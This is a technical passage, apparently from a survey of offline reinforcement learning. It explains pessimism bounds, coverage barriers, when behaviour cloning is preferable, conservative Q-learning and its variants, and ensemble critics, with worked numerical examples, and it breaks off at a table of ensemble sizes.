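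Rashidinejad and colleagues turn this into a guarantee based on coverage. With N trials, the expected loss is at most of order √(C*/N), ignoring logarithmic factors. In the example, C* is 1.0002 if A is the best action and 5,001 if B is. They also show that picking the action with the highest average can fail badly on good data. For any N of at least 500, there is a problem in which the best action makes up over 90% of the data and this rule still loses nearly 0.3 on average.

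Imitation would also have picked A, because A is the most common action. When the best action makes up more than half the data, the error of picking the most common one falls exponentially with N, much faster than the bound guaranteed for pessimism. When its share is below half, imitation can fail completely, but the guarantee for pessimism still holds. A very strong penalty turns the pessimistic learner into an imitator, and a very weak one makes it rely on the averages. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single penalty strength achieves the best rate in both situations. With two or more states and still only one decision per run, however, one setting of the penalty is near-optimal for every C*.

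### Pessimism over many steps

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend the argument to tasks of H steps. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, begins at the last step and works backwards. At each step h it does the following:

1. Estimate the reward plus the value of the next state from the data.
2. Subtract a penalty Γ_h(s,a), which must be at least as large as the error in that estimate, with high probability, for every state and action.
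3. Clip the result to lie between 0 and the largest reward still obtainable.
4. Choose the highest-scoring action in each state, and use its score as that state's value when moving back to step h − 1.

If the penalties are valid, the learned policy π̂ satisfies

value of π* − value of π̂ ≤ 2 · Σ_h average of Γ_h(s,a) along the path of the best policy π*

This bound does not include the learned policy's own path. To see why, let e_h(s,a) be the correct one-step target, computed from the learner's own value for the next state, minus the learner's score. Jin and colleagues show that the loss equals the sum of e_h along the best policy's path, minus the sum of e_h along the learned policy's path, plus a term that is never positive when the policy picks the highest-scoring actions.

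Without pessimism, e_h tends to be negative along the learned path because the learner chose that path for its high scores. Subtracting the sum along this path then adds to the loss. Jin and colleagues call this spurious correlation. The penalty makes e_h at least zero everywhere, so subtracting the sum can no longer add to the loss. It also keeps e_h below 2Γ_h, which gives the bound.

Suppose, for simplicity, that Γ is 1/√n for a state-action pair recorded n times. In a ten-step task where the data contain each step of the best path 400 times, the loss is at most 2 × 10 × 0.05 = 1, out of a possible return of 10. This bound does not depend on how often other routes appear. The learned policy can therefore do much better than the behaviour policy μ, even if most of the data come from bad routes. The algorithm does not constrain the learned policy to stay close to μ.

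What remains is uncertainty about the best path itself, and no algorithm can remove that. Jin and colleagues prove that for any method there is a problem and a dataset on which its loss is at least proportional to this uncertainty. They work with linear models, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a known feature vector φ(s,a), and the penalty has an explicit form:

Γ_h(s,a) = β √( φᵀ Λ_h⁻¹ φ )

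Λ_h is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the data for step h, so the penalty is small in directions the data cover well. Deep critics have no comparable formula with a guarantee, so practical methods lower the critic's values on unseen actions or measure disagreement within an ensemble. The theorem applies to these methods only to the extent that their substitutes for the penalty bound the error.

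Even where the theory applies, the guarantees can be very loose. For a tabular problem with S states and N samples, Rashidinejad and colleagues bound the loss by √( S·C* / ((1 − γ)⁵N) ), up to constants and logarithmic factors. At γ = 0.99, returns can reach 100, and reducing this bound to 10 takes about 100 million samples per state even when C* = 1.

### Coverage and a good function class are not enough

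The critic must also be able to represent the true values, a condition known as realisability. *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) proves that realisability and good coverage are not enough for offline learning, although they are for supervised learning. In its counterexample, the data cover every policy with a coverage constant of at most 16, and the learner only has to choose between two candidate value functions, one of which is exactly right for all policies. Any method still needs on the order of S^(1/3) samples to avoid a large loss, where S is the number of states. S has no limit in a continuous state space, so no fixed number of samples is enough for every such problem.

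The agent in this counterexample makes only one decision that matters. Action 1 leads to a known reward of about 3/8 per step. Action 2 leads to a random member of a hidden group of middle states. From there the agent moves to X, which pays 1 per step forever, or to Y, which pays nothing. Middle states outside the group lead to Z or Y instead, but no policy can reach them. The learner has to decide which of two worlds produced its data:

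| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of middle states in the hidden group | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of X from inside the group | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of Z from outside the group | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Better action | 1 | 2 |

The dataset samples all the middle states equally, including the unreachable ones. In both worlds, 1/8 of the transitions from these states end in X, 3/8 in Z and 1/2 in Y, so the overall frequencies don't distinguish the worlds. The reward at Z would, but it is missing from the data, which coverage allows because no policy reaches Z. The learner would have to connect several records of the same middle state, but hardly any state appears twice when there are far more states than samples.

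The difficulty comes from irrelevant data that the learner cannot recognise as irrelevant. Che compares this to a cleaning robot whose dataset includes records of it sitting on a shelf, which it could never reach by itself. Collecting the data with real policies does not fully solve this, because those policies can still visit unimportant states disproportionately often. Even with data collected this way, Foster and colleagues prove that the number of samples must grow either polynomially with the number of states or exponentially with the coverage constant or the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ).

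Later work found combinations of conditions that do suffice, at least for linear value functions. Che lists a 2024 result by Tkachuk and colleagues, which uses complete recorded runs instead of separate transitions and needs data that cover every policy. The number of runs in that bound grows as H⁷, where H is the number of steps in a run, and this factor is 10¹⁴ for 100 steps. Golowich and Moitra (2024) need coverage of only one policy, but they assume Bellman completeness, which means that the critic can represent the training target computed from any function it can represent. Enlarging the function class, for example by using a bigger network, can break this condition, because each added function brings a new target that the class must also contain.

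Foster and colleagues' counterexample also depends on random transitions. In deterministic environments, realisability and coverage of every policy are enough, so the result is less relevant to a deterministic simulator than to a hospital.

### When cloning is hard to beat

These results compare a learner with the best policy. A user with a set of demonstrations wants to know whether offline reinforcement learning is worth the trouble at all. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compare guarantees for the two approaches in tasks where the return of a run never exceeds 1, as when the only reward is for success. With H = 1/(1 − γ), and ignoring constants and logarithms, the losses are at most

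cloning: (C* − 1)H/2 + SH/N

pessimistic offline learning: √( C*SH/N ) + C*SH/N

The first term for cloning does not shrink with more data. At H = 100, a C* of only 1.01 makes it 0.5, half the largest possible return. But when C* is exactly 1, that term disappears, and Kumar and colleagues prove that no method can improve on SH/N in the worst case. The remaining loss comes from states missing from the demonstrations, and without assumptions about generalisation, a critic provides no more information about those states than a cloned policy does.

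C* can exceed 1 even if the expert never makes a mistake, for instance when the robot starts from different positions after deployment. Offline learning also has an advantage over cloning when only a few states are critical. A robot crossing a wide room can head in many directions and still reach the door, but at the doorway it has to be precise. Offline learning can use rewards to identify that many actions in the room are good enough, while cloning tries to copy the expert's exact choice everywhere. The proof for this case makes the fairly restrictive assumptions that critical states take up at most 1/H of the agent's time and that the data contain every state-action pair at least a minimum number of times.

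The third favourable case is noisy data in long tasks. Data from an expert who sometimes errs include mistakes and recoveries, which perfect demonstrations lack. If these data still cover the best policy well, the bound for offline learning grows with the horizon H as √H, while the bound for cloning an equal amount of expert data grows as H.

The experiments mostly agree with this. Kumar and colleagues used conservative Q-learning (CQL) as the offline method and gave it the same amount of data as cloning. These are the success rates, in percent, on three simulated manipulation tasks:

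| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL untuned, expert data | CQL tuned, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open and grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| Close, open and grasp | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Pick, place, open and grasp | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 85.7 |

Noisy data helped far more than tuning did, but on expert data CQL was worth using only when tuned. Across 11 tasks with expert data, untuned CQL beat cloning on one. Tuned CQL had a higher average than cloning on eight, though in some cases the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. The tuning used only the fixed dataset and adjusted the critic's regularisation according to how its values behaved during training. Kumar and colleagues reported cloning's best checkpoint, which gave it an advantage.

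In the large AntMaze, cloning succeeded 4.8% of the time and tuned CQL never succeeded. In the medium maze, their success rates were close on ordinary expert data (53.2% for cloning and 55.9% for CQL). CQL did better when the expert's runs began from more varied positions (55.2% for cloning and 67.0% for CQL).

Brandfonbrener and colleagues' one-step method did better than its iterative counterpart on medium-quality locomotion data, but CQL clearly beat the one-step method on seven Atari games with noisy data. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a single step of policy improvement is not enough when the behaviour policy rarely takes the best actions, or when a good run has to combine parts of several poor ones, which would fit both results.

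### Good scores from wrong rewards

A policy can beat cloning without learning anything from the rewards. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained the offline method ATAC on the D4RL data for Hopper, the one-legged robot, after replacing the true rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negatives of the true rewards. The resulting policies often did much better than both the behaviour policy and cloning, and sometimes outperformed policies trained on the true rewards. They also kept the robot upright for longer. Similar effects appeared with four other methods, including CQL, and on dozens of datasets.

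Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism combined with the way people collect data. Recording usually stops when a robot falls, so only runs in which it stays upright continue for long. Suppose every reward is zero and the learner applies a penalty of 1 for each step outside the data. At γ = 0.99, a fall after 50 steps that leaves the robot outside the data for good gives a total discounted penalty of about 60, while a fall after 500 steps gives less than 1. Training therefore favours staying upright, which is a large part of the Hopper task, even though every reward is zero.

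The same thing happens in a small grid world with a key to reach and lava to avoid. Recording stopped early whenever the agent touched lava, while an agent that reached the key could stay there. Pessimistic value iteration learned to reach the key from all three kinds of wrong reward, but cloning failed. Choosing a recorded action at every step is not enough, because the action may come from a run that was about to end. Pessimism also lowers the value of actions that lead out of the data later, because the penalty for leaving the data passes back through the value estimates.

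Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic method approximately maximises whatever reward it is given, subject to staying within the data over the long term. If every policy that stays within the data is nearly optimal, the choice of reward has little effect on how well the learned policy performs.

Benchmark scores are weak evidence of a critic's quality, because a high score on Hopper may mean that the critic ranked actions correctly, or only that the method avoided unfamiliar states in a dataset where familiar states are good. Li and colleagues recommend also training each method on wrong rewards, so that the difference in score shows how much the true rewards contributed. Comparing a method only with behaviour cloning cannot separate the two explanations, because cloning lacks the long-term preference for staying within the data.

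Broader data weaken this protection. They may contain a better policy, but they also give the learner more ways to do badly while staying within the data, so errors in the reward matter more. Li and colleagues warn that if staying within the data conflicts with the intended task, even correct rewards will not produce the right behaviour.

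## Lowering the critic's values on unseen actions

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced conservative Q-learning (CQL) in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. CQL makes a deep critic pessimistic without needing a formula for the critic's error. It adds two terms to the critic's loss, one that lowers high values and one that raises the values of recorded actions.

### How conservative Q-learning works

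The most widely used version minimises

α · average over recorded states of [ log Σₐ exp Q(s,a) − average of Q(s,a) over recorded actions ] + ½ · average over D of [ Q(s,a) − target ]²

The last term is the ordinary TD loss. The log-sum-exp term is a soft maximum over all actions. Suppose a state has one recorded action with a score of 1 and two unseen actions with scores of 1 and 4. The soft maximum is 4.09, just above the highest score. Its gradient with respect to each action's score is that action's share of the total of exp Q, so this term lowers the score of 4 with a weight of 0.91 and the other two scores with a weight of about 0.05 each. The second term raises the recorded action's score with a weight of 1, for a net upward weight of 0.95.

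The TD loss keeps the value of a recorded action near its target, but no such term acts on unseen actions. Their values therefore keep falling, at a slowing rate, unless the network's shared weights prevent it. Calibrated Q-learning, a later variant, sets a lower limit on these values.

The coefficient α weights both extra terms relative to the TD loss. Kumar and colleagues adjusted it automatically during training for robot control and kept it fixed for Atari games. CQL doesn't require a model of the behaviour policy, and they implemented it by adding about 20 lines of code to a standard online algorithm.

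With continuous actions, the sum becomes an integral, which the algorithm estimates from sampled actions. The estimate gets noisier as the number of action dimensions grows. On a simulated robotic hand with 24 degrees of freedom, a variant that draws its samples from the previous policy trained more steadily. The integral would be even harder to estimate for an action chunk of forty numbers.

### What the lower bound covers

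The effect of the two terms is easiest to see when the critic is a table and the downward push follows the current policy π instead of the soft maximum. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

Q(s,a) = target − α · ( π(a|s)/μ(a|s) − 1 )

CQL therefore lowers the values of actions that π takes more often than the behaviour policy μ, and raises the values of actions that π takes less often. Suppose μ picks a common action 90% of the time and a rare one 10% of the time, while π picks each 50% of the time. At α = 1, the common action's value rises by 0.44 and the rare action's value falls by 4. The average value under π falls by 1.78.

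This average is never an increase, because the average of π/μ − 1 under π equals Σ(π − μ)²/μ, a weighted sum of squares. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies this sum as the Pearson χ² divergence between the two policies. Bootstrapping accumulates the reduction over time steps, so if every state were like this one, the critic would underestimate the policy's value by 178 at γ = 0.99.

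With a finite dataset, sampling error can push the estimate back up, so α has to be large enough to outweigh it. When it is, with high probability the critic's average score for π in every recorded state is no higher than the true value of π there. The required α falls as the dataset grows. It rises without limit as π approaches μ, because the downward and upward pushes then nearly cancel while the sampling error remains.

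The proof assumes bounded rewards, a critic that can represent every update exactly, and a dataset in which every action appears in every recorded state. Kumar and colleagues make the last assumption for simplicity, but it excludes the case of missing actions, which causes most of the problems. They extend the result to linear critics and some neural networks, and leave a rigorous theory for deep networks to later work. For the version with the soft maximum, the policy must also change slowly, so they give it a lower learning rate than the critic.

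The guarantee also applies only to the policy's average score. Individual actions can still be overrated, as the common action is in the example. Best-of-N selects actions by these individual scores, and the resulting policy differs from the π in the theorem. The guarantee therefore does not cover training a critic with CQL and then picking the best of 100 samples.

Kumar and colleagues prove, again in the tabular case, that the best policy under CQL maximises the return estimated from the data minus a multiple of its χ² divergence from μ. CQL is therefore a form of behaviour regularisation, although it never compares the two policies explicitly. The χ² divergence grows much faster than the KL divergence as the policies move apart. For example, the χ² divergence of Normal(τ,1) from Normal(0,1) is exp(τ²) − 1, which is about 54 at τ = 2, where the KL divergence is 2.

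The formula may also explain why CQL can perform badly on poor data. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* tested CQL on mixtures of random and expert data from Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and found that its scores fell as the random share grew. If half the data come from an expert whose action a random policy hardly ever takes, the penalty for copying the expert is about α. If only a tenth do, the penalty rises to about 9α, although the action is just as good.

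### The results of 2020

CQL roughly matched the best earlier methods on datasets from a single policy, but made large gains on datasets that mixed policies. On Hopper data that combined random and expert runs, CQL scored 110.5, while no competitor exceeded 11.1. On the two medium AntMaze datasets, it scored 61.2 and 53.7, compared with previous bests of 0 and 8. It reached only about 15 in the large maze, but every competitor scored zero. On the Atari game Q*bert, with 1% of the recorded data, CQL earned 14,012 points and the best alternative earned 384. On one robotic-hand dataset, however, behavioural cloning scored 56.9, while the better of two CQL variants scored 40.3.

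Kumar and colleagues also compared the critic's estimates with the returns the policies earned. On three Hopper datasets, CQL underestimated by 43, 11 and 7, while BEAR, which constrains the policy rather than the critic, overestimated by 66, 1,399 and 4. Without the term that raises the values of recorded actions, CQL's underestimates grew to 151, 23 and 157, so that term removes much unnecessary pessimism. CQL's underestimates are direct evidence that the lower bound can hold for deep networks in practice, though only on one simulated robot.

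### Too little pessimism and too much

A lower bound says nothing about how much return the policy gives up. In the earlier Gaussian example, the behaviour policy was Normal(0,1), the true value of an action was a − a²/4, and the critic had learned the straight line Q(a) = a. Now add a penalty, so that the critic becomes a − c·a². This is a simplified stand-in for CQL, whose penalty depends on the policy. Completing the square gives the optimal regularised policy:

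Normal( τ/(1 + 2cτ), 1/(1 + 2cτ) )

With any penalty, the policy settles on the single action a = 1/(2c) as τ grows. The table gives its true average value.

| τ | c = 0 | c = 1/16 | c = 1/4 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| 4 | −0.25 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| 8 | −8.25 | −0.13 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| 16 | −48.25 | −1.86 | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| Limit | −∞ | −8 | 1 | 0.44 |

At c = 1/4 the penalty exactly cancels the critic's error, so a larger τ always helps and the policy finds the true optimum. At c = 1 the critic underrates every action except zero. The policy stops at a = 0.5, where the critic's score is 0.25 and the true value is 0.44. The lower bound holds, but the policy achieves less than half of the maximum true value.

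The weak penalty, c = 1/16, looks best at small τ. The policy's value peaks at 0.81 near τ = 2.8, compared with 0.75 without a penalty, and falls below imitation at τ = 8.5 instead of 4. As τ grows further, the policy ends at a = 8, where the critic's estimate is 4 but the true value is −8. For any c below about 0.118, the limit is worse than the behaviour policy's −0.25. For c between 0.118 and 0.25, the policy overshoots the optimum but still beats imitation.

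So a weak penalty delays the failure, while a strong one reduces the gains. A weak penalty is enough if τ is small, but not if the policy is meant to follow the critic closely. The right c depends on the size of the critic's error, which can't be determined from the dataset.

### Choosing which unseen actions to penalise

Several methods try to avoid this trade-off by penalising fewer actions. *Strategically Conservative Q-Learning* (2024) lowers only the values of actions that lie too far from the data for the network to interpolate. Other methods differ mainly in which actions they penalise.

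For Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, an overrated action does no harm as long as it scores below the best action in the data. Their method, MCQ, fits a VAE to the recorded actions. For each state in a training batch, it then does the following:

1. Draw an action from the current policy.
2. Draw ten actions from the VAE and take the highest critic score among them. With two critics, use the lower of their two results.
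3. Train the critic to give the policy's action that score.

If the best of the ten actions has a value of 5 and the policy's action has a value of 9, training lowers the 9 to 5. It would also raise a value of 2 to 5, which CQL would never do for an unseen action. The total loss gives weight λ to the ordinary TD loss, which keeps the values of recorded actions close to their own targets, and 1 − λ to the new loss. Lyu and colleagues prove that, in the tabular setting, the resulting policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy.

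They also prove a bound on overestimation when the VAE is imperfect. Let ε be the total variation distance between the VAE's distribution and the true behaviour policy, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of actions. With N samples, the new target can exceed the best supported score by at most

( 1 − (1 − 2ε)ᴺ ) · r_max / (1 − γ)

Lyu and colleagues conclude that "erroneous overestimation" will not occur, but their bound is loose. With ε = 0.01, N = 10, γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, it allows an excess of 18 when no return can exceed 100, and raising ε to 0.05 increases the allowed excess to 65. A VAE can easily be that inaccurate when the recorded actions form separate clusters, and Lyu and colleagues suggest a different generative model for such data.

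On 15 locomotion datasets, MCQ averaged 79.2, compared with 67.3 for CQL and 68.9 for implicit Q-learning, which trains its critic only on recorded actions. Much of the gain came from poor data, such as Hopper's random dataset, where MCQ scored 31.8 and CQL 7.9. However, Lyu and colleagues tuned λ for each task but took the competing scores from standard code or earlier papers. Values of λ from 0.7 to just below 1 usually worked, but at 0.5 or 0.3 the critic's estimates collapsed.

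#### Actions the robot cannot perform

Layer normalisation stops a critic's values from diverging, but *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) shows that it doesn't stop the highest value from being at the outer edge of the action range. The experiment trained critics only on recorded actions, then searched for the action with the highest value. On medium Hopper data, recorded actions averaged 0.62 of the maximum possible length, while the highest-valued actions averaged 0.95 without layer normalisation and 0.94 with it.

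The paper's method, PARS, trains the critic to predict the lowest possible return for actions that the robot cannot perform. If each motor accepts commands between −1 and 1, the penalised commands are 100 to 1,000 times larger. This wide gap keeps the penalty from distorting values inside the feasible range, but the critic's values must still fall somewhere beyond the data.

PARS also multiplies all the rewards by a constant. Layer normalisation confines the network's internal features to a fixed range, so the network must distinguish more finely between actions to produce larger differences in value. In a two-dimensional test, the true value rose with distance from the centre, and the data stopped at a radius of 0.5. Even with layer normalisation, the critic overestimated values outside the data. Scaling the values up by a factor of up to 100 lowered these estimates, because updates inside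 the data had less effect outside it. Larger rewards without layer normalisation did not help. As a side effect, scaling also multiplies the effective τ by the same constant unless the policy's loss rescales the critic's scores.

PARS matched or beat earlier methods across the D4RL tasks and did especially well in AntMaze Ultra, a larger maze than the standard ones. It also uses four to ten critics and a cloning term, so its scores are not due to the penalty and the scaling alone. By design, the penalty does little about gaps between recorded actions, such as the unrecorded action 0 in the earlier obstacle example, which is well inside the feasible range. Action chunks may have many such gaps, since recorded chunks lie close to a thin curved surface.

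#### Rewarding unseen actions that look useful

Advantage-based diffusion actor-critic (ADAC), from Chen, Yan and Zhao (2025), in *Taming OOD Actions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, penalises some unseen actions and gives others a bonus. Before training the policy, it fits three models to the data: a diffusion model of the behaviour policy, a network that predicts the next state, and a state-value function V. To judge an action, ADAC predicts the state it leads to and looks up that state's value. It does the same for 25 actions from the behaviour model and subtracts a chosen quantile of their values. The difference is the action's advantage A, and the critic's target becomes

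r + γ · [ Q(s′,a′) + λ·A(a′|s′) ]

If the quantile is 6, an action that leads to a state worth 8 gets a bonus of 2λ, and one that leads to a state worth 3 gets a penalty of 3λ. The comparison does not include the immediate reward.

ADAC thus treats an action as dangerous when its predicted consequences are poor, regardless of how familiar the action is. For an unseen action, though, the prediction comes from a network that was not trained on that action's consequences, and V may be evaluating a state that is not in the data either. An error in either model can therefore add a bonus to the action's value, and the policy then learns to exploit that error as it would an error in the critic. Chen and colleagues prove that the extra term changes the critic's values by at most 2λR/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest reward. At γ = 0.99 and λ = R = 1, this bound is 20,000, although true values cannot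 exceed 100.

The most direct test of ADAC on unseen actions uses a point that moves through a maze and earns a reward only at the goal. The dataset contains 853 successful but roundabout runs along three routes, each run at least 175 steps long, although the shortest route takes about 142. Diffusion-QL, which is ADAC without the advantage term, mostly followed the three recorded routes. Many of ADAC's 300 test runs went straight to the goal, a path absent from the data. The motion of a point is easy to predict, so this is a favourable case for ADAC.

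On nine D4RL locomotion datasets, ADAC averaged 91.2 and Diffusion-QL 88.0. On six AntMaze datasets, the averages were 80.6 and 69.6. But Chen and colleagues took the Diffusion-QL scores from earlier work, and the stabilised version of Diffusion-QL in Yue and colleagues' experiments did as well as ADAC on AntMaze. The AntMaze gain is therefore weak evidence that rewarding unseen actions was necessary. A low quantile threshold, which produces more bonuses, worked better in AntMaze, while locomotion needed a higher one.

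#### Detecting unseen actions with a diffusion model

*Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces DOSER, which first checks whether an action is in the data, a step ADAC lacks. It trains one diffusion model on recorded actions and another on recorded states. To test an action, it adds noise, has the action model remove the noise in a single step, and compares the result with the original. If the difference is large, it treats the action as unseen.

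The obstacle example shows why this can work. If all recorded actions are −1 or +1 and the noise has standard deviation σ, the best estimate of the original action from a noisy value x is tanh(x/σ²). With σ = 0.3 and a noise draw of 0.2, the recorded action +1 becomes 1.2, and the model restores it almost exactly. The unseen action 0 becomes 0.2, which the model maps to 0.98, an error of nearly 1. With more noise, however, the test can flag the wrong action. At σ = 2 and a draw of 1.35, the error is 0.33 for the unseen action and 0.47 for the recorded one.

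Once DOSER has flagged an action, it predicts the next state and compares values, much as ADAC does. It penalises harmful unseen actions and gives promising ones a bonus. Wang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods across offline benchmarks, with the clearest advantage on data from poor policies. *Beyond Penalization* acknowledges that the method depends on the accuracy of both the detector and the learned dynamics, and that repeated diffusion sampling is slow. Even when the detector correctly identifies an action as unfamiliar, deciding whether that action is good still requires extrapolation.

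### Whether structure matters more than amount

Lyu and colleagues argue that pessimism should be as mild as possible. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) dispute this in *Generalization in offline RL*, arguing that the structure of pessimism is more important than its amount. Structure here means whether the lowered values keep the symmetries of the true values. For example, if rotating the whole scene doesn't change the best action, it shouldn't change the penalty either.

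Weltevrede and colleagues test agents on a two-joint arm whose shoulder can sit anywhere on a circle and whose hand has to reach the centre. The agent chooses among nine combinations of torques. It trains with the shoulder at four positions, 90° apart, and is then tested at 100 other positions. In the first experiment, which involved no offline reinforcement learning, they trained an agent online at one position and copied its values to the other three by rotation. They then lowered these values in two ways and trained a new network to reproduce the lowered ones.

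The symmetric version subtracts an amount η from every action except the best. The asymmetric version subtracts only 0.01 from those actions, and then also shifts the values of two of them by amounts that depend on the shoulder's position, up to a total reduction of η. These are the average returns over 50 runs, where the maximum is about 1:

| η | Symmetric, training | Symmetric, test | Asymmetric, training | Asymmetric, test |
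|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.23 |

Strong pessimism helped at new positions when the values were symmetric, but more pessimism made the results worse when they were asymmetric. Part of the symmetric version's advantage may come from a larger margin between the best action and the rest. Symmetric pessimism widens that margin by η, which makes the best action easier to identify, while the asymmetric version guarantees a margin of only 0.01. Up to η = 1, asymmetry lowered the test return only from 0.76 to 0.68. The collapse at η = 10 came with a failure at the training positions too, so it isn't purely a failure to generalise.

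A small example from the proofs shows the danger of asymmetry. An agent starts somewhere on a circle. Action 1 ends the run with a reward of 1, while actions 2 and 3 earn nothing and leave the agent where it is. At γ = 0.95, the true values of the three actions are 1, 0.95 and 0.95 everywhere. The training values match these, except that 1 is subtracted from action 2 at 90°, from both actions 2 and 3 at 180°, and from action 3 at 270°. Every training value is therefore at or below the true one, but a network that continues the pattern smoothly around the circle can still overestimate between the training points. It gives action 3 a value of 1.16 at 45°, so an agent there picks action 3 forever and earns nothing.

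Weltevrede and colleagues state a theorem for very wide networks. If the lowered values are symmetric and the best action leads by a sufficient margin, the policy is optimal at new positions with high probability, however large the pessimism. The proof has a gap. It bounds the magnitude of the lowered values by that of the true ones because the lowered values are smaller, but a value lowered from 1 to −9 has nine times the magnitude. Without this step, the required margin grows with the pessimism. The margin of the symmetric targets in the experiment grows in the same way, which may be why they did well.

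The second set of experiments does use offline reinforcement learning, with ten recorded runs from a single shoulder position and 20 training runs per method. Weltevrede and colleagues compared training on rotated copies of the data with a consistency loss, which penalises the network for giving different outputs before and after a rotation. These are the test returns:

| Method and data | No rotation | Rotated copies | Consistency loss |
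|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Q-learning, expert | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Implicit Q-learning, mixed | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Implicit Q-learning, suboptimal | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| CQL, expert | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| CQL, mixed | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| CQL, suboptimal | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Enforcing the symmetry clearly helps the arm at new positions, but these experiments do not compare different amounts of pessimism, so they cannot show that the structure of the pessimism matters more than the amount. For implicit Q-learning, the gains in the table came from applying the rotations to the policy. Applying the consistency loss only to the critic, where the pessimism is, left the returns at 0.52, 0.33 and 0.32, about the same as with no rotation.

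The claim is also hard to extend to overoptimisation, because the theorems assume that the best action already has the highest score in every training state. This rules out cases where the critic overrates a bad action and the penalty is too small to correct it. In the Gaussian example, the penalty c·a² has the same shape as the critic's error, and its size alone determines whether the policy ends at 1, 0.44 or −8. MCQ and ADAC do not settle the question either, because each changes both which actions are penalised and by how much.

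## Ensembles and critics trained only on actions in the data

MCQ, ADAC and DOSER each fit a generative model to the data in order to decide which actions to penalise. An ensemble needs no such model. It consists of several critics trained on the same dataset, and the penalty on an action is proportional to how much they disagree about it. The target becomes

r + γ · [ mean of Q̄ᵢ(s′,a′) − ρ · standard deviation of Q̄ᵢ(s′,a′) ]

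where the mean and standard deviation run over the critics i, and ρ sets the strength of the pessimism. The bracket is a lower confidence bound, like the one computed from trial counts in the choice between 10,000 trials and two, except that disagreement replaces the count.

The critics usually have the same architecture and loss, and differ only in their random initial weights. The loss trains them all toward the same target on a recorded action, so their values for it end up close together. An unseen action has no target, so each critic's value for it depends on how that critic's weights extrapolate. A wide spread in the critics' values therefore suggests that the data do not determine the action's value.

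### Five critics and three actions

Suppose five critics score three actions, and ρ = 1.

| Action | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10.2, 9.8, 10.1, 9.9 | 10 | 0.14 | 9.86 |
| B | 14, 6, 13, 7, 15 | 11 | 3.74 | 7.26 |
| C | 12, 12.1, 11.9, 12, 12 | 12 | 0.06 | 11.94 |

B has a higher mean than A, but the penalty reverses that order, as it should when the critics disagree this much. The rule then chooses C, whose true value is 5. All five critics overestimate C by about 7, and a shared error doesn't increase the standard deviation. Increasing ρ widens C's lead over A, because C has the smallest standard deviation.

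Ensemble members can easily share the same errors. In the earlier Gaussian example, the critic fitted the straight line Q(a) = a to a curved value function. Five linear critics trained to convergence on the same data would all find that line, because the least-squares fit has only one solution, so they would agree at a = 4 and all be wrong by 4. Deep networks can differ more, but they still train on the same data and often have the same biases. Shared errors are one way that best-of-N can collapse even when a pessimistic ensemble scores the actions.

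### Five hundred critics, or fifty with different slopes

Many online algorithms train two critics and use the lower value. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) tests the effect of using more critics. It modifies soft actor-critic (SAC), an online algorithm that rewards the policy for staying random, by replacing its two critics with N. The resulting algorithm, SAC-N, uses the lowest of the N values in both the targets and the policy's objective.

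Taking the minimum of the critics' scores amounts to using a lower confidence bound. For normally distributed scores, the lowest of N is on average about 0.56 standard deviations below the mean when N = 2, 1.54 when N = 10 and 3.04 when N = 500. To check that the penalty is larger for actions outside the data, An and colleagues trained ten critics on medium HalfCheetah data. Throughout training, the critics disagreed more about random actions than about recorded ones, and the difference in penalty grew with N.

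Over 18 locomotion datasets, plain SAC averaged 16.2, CQL 73.7 and SAC-N 84.5. On medium Hopper data, SAC scored 0.8 and SAC-N 100.3. SAC-N has no model of the behaviour policy and no explicit penalty on unseen actions, and its policy moved further from the recorded actions than CQL's. Adding critics did not help CQL in the same way. On medium Hopper data, its score fell from 61.9 with two critics to 43.7 with 100, perhaps because the two forms of pessimism were too strong together.

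SAC-N's success on Hopper took hundreds of critics. An and colleagues traced this to the critics' slopes. If all the critics agree at a recorded action a, their disagreement a short distance k away in direction w is approximately

variance of Q(s, a + kw) ≈ k² · wᵀ Var(∇ₐQᵢ) w

where ∇ₐQᵢ is the gradient of critic i with respect to the action. When the gradients point the same way, there is a direction in which the critics barely disagree, and the policy can move along it without penalty. The earlier pair Q₁ = u + 0.75v and Q₂ = u − 0.75v would make a good ensemble in this respect, because the two disagree as soon as v leaves zero. Two copies of Q₁ would not.

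Their second method, ensemble-diversified actor-critic (EDAC), adds a term to the critics' loss that penalises the average cosine similarity between their gradients at recorded actions. The critics can still agree on the values of those actions, but they have to extrapolate in different directions. An and colleagues used these ensemble sizes:

| Robot | SAC-N | EDAC |
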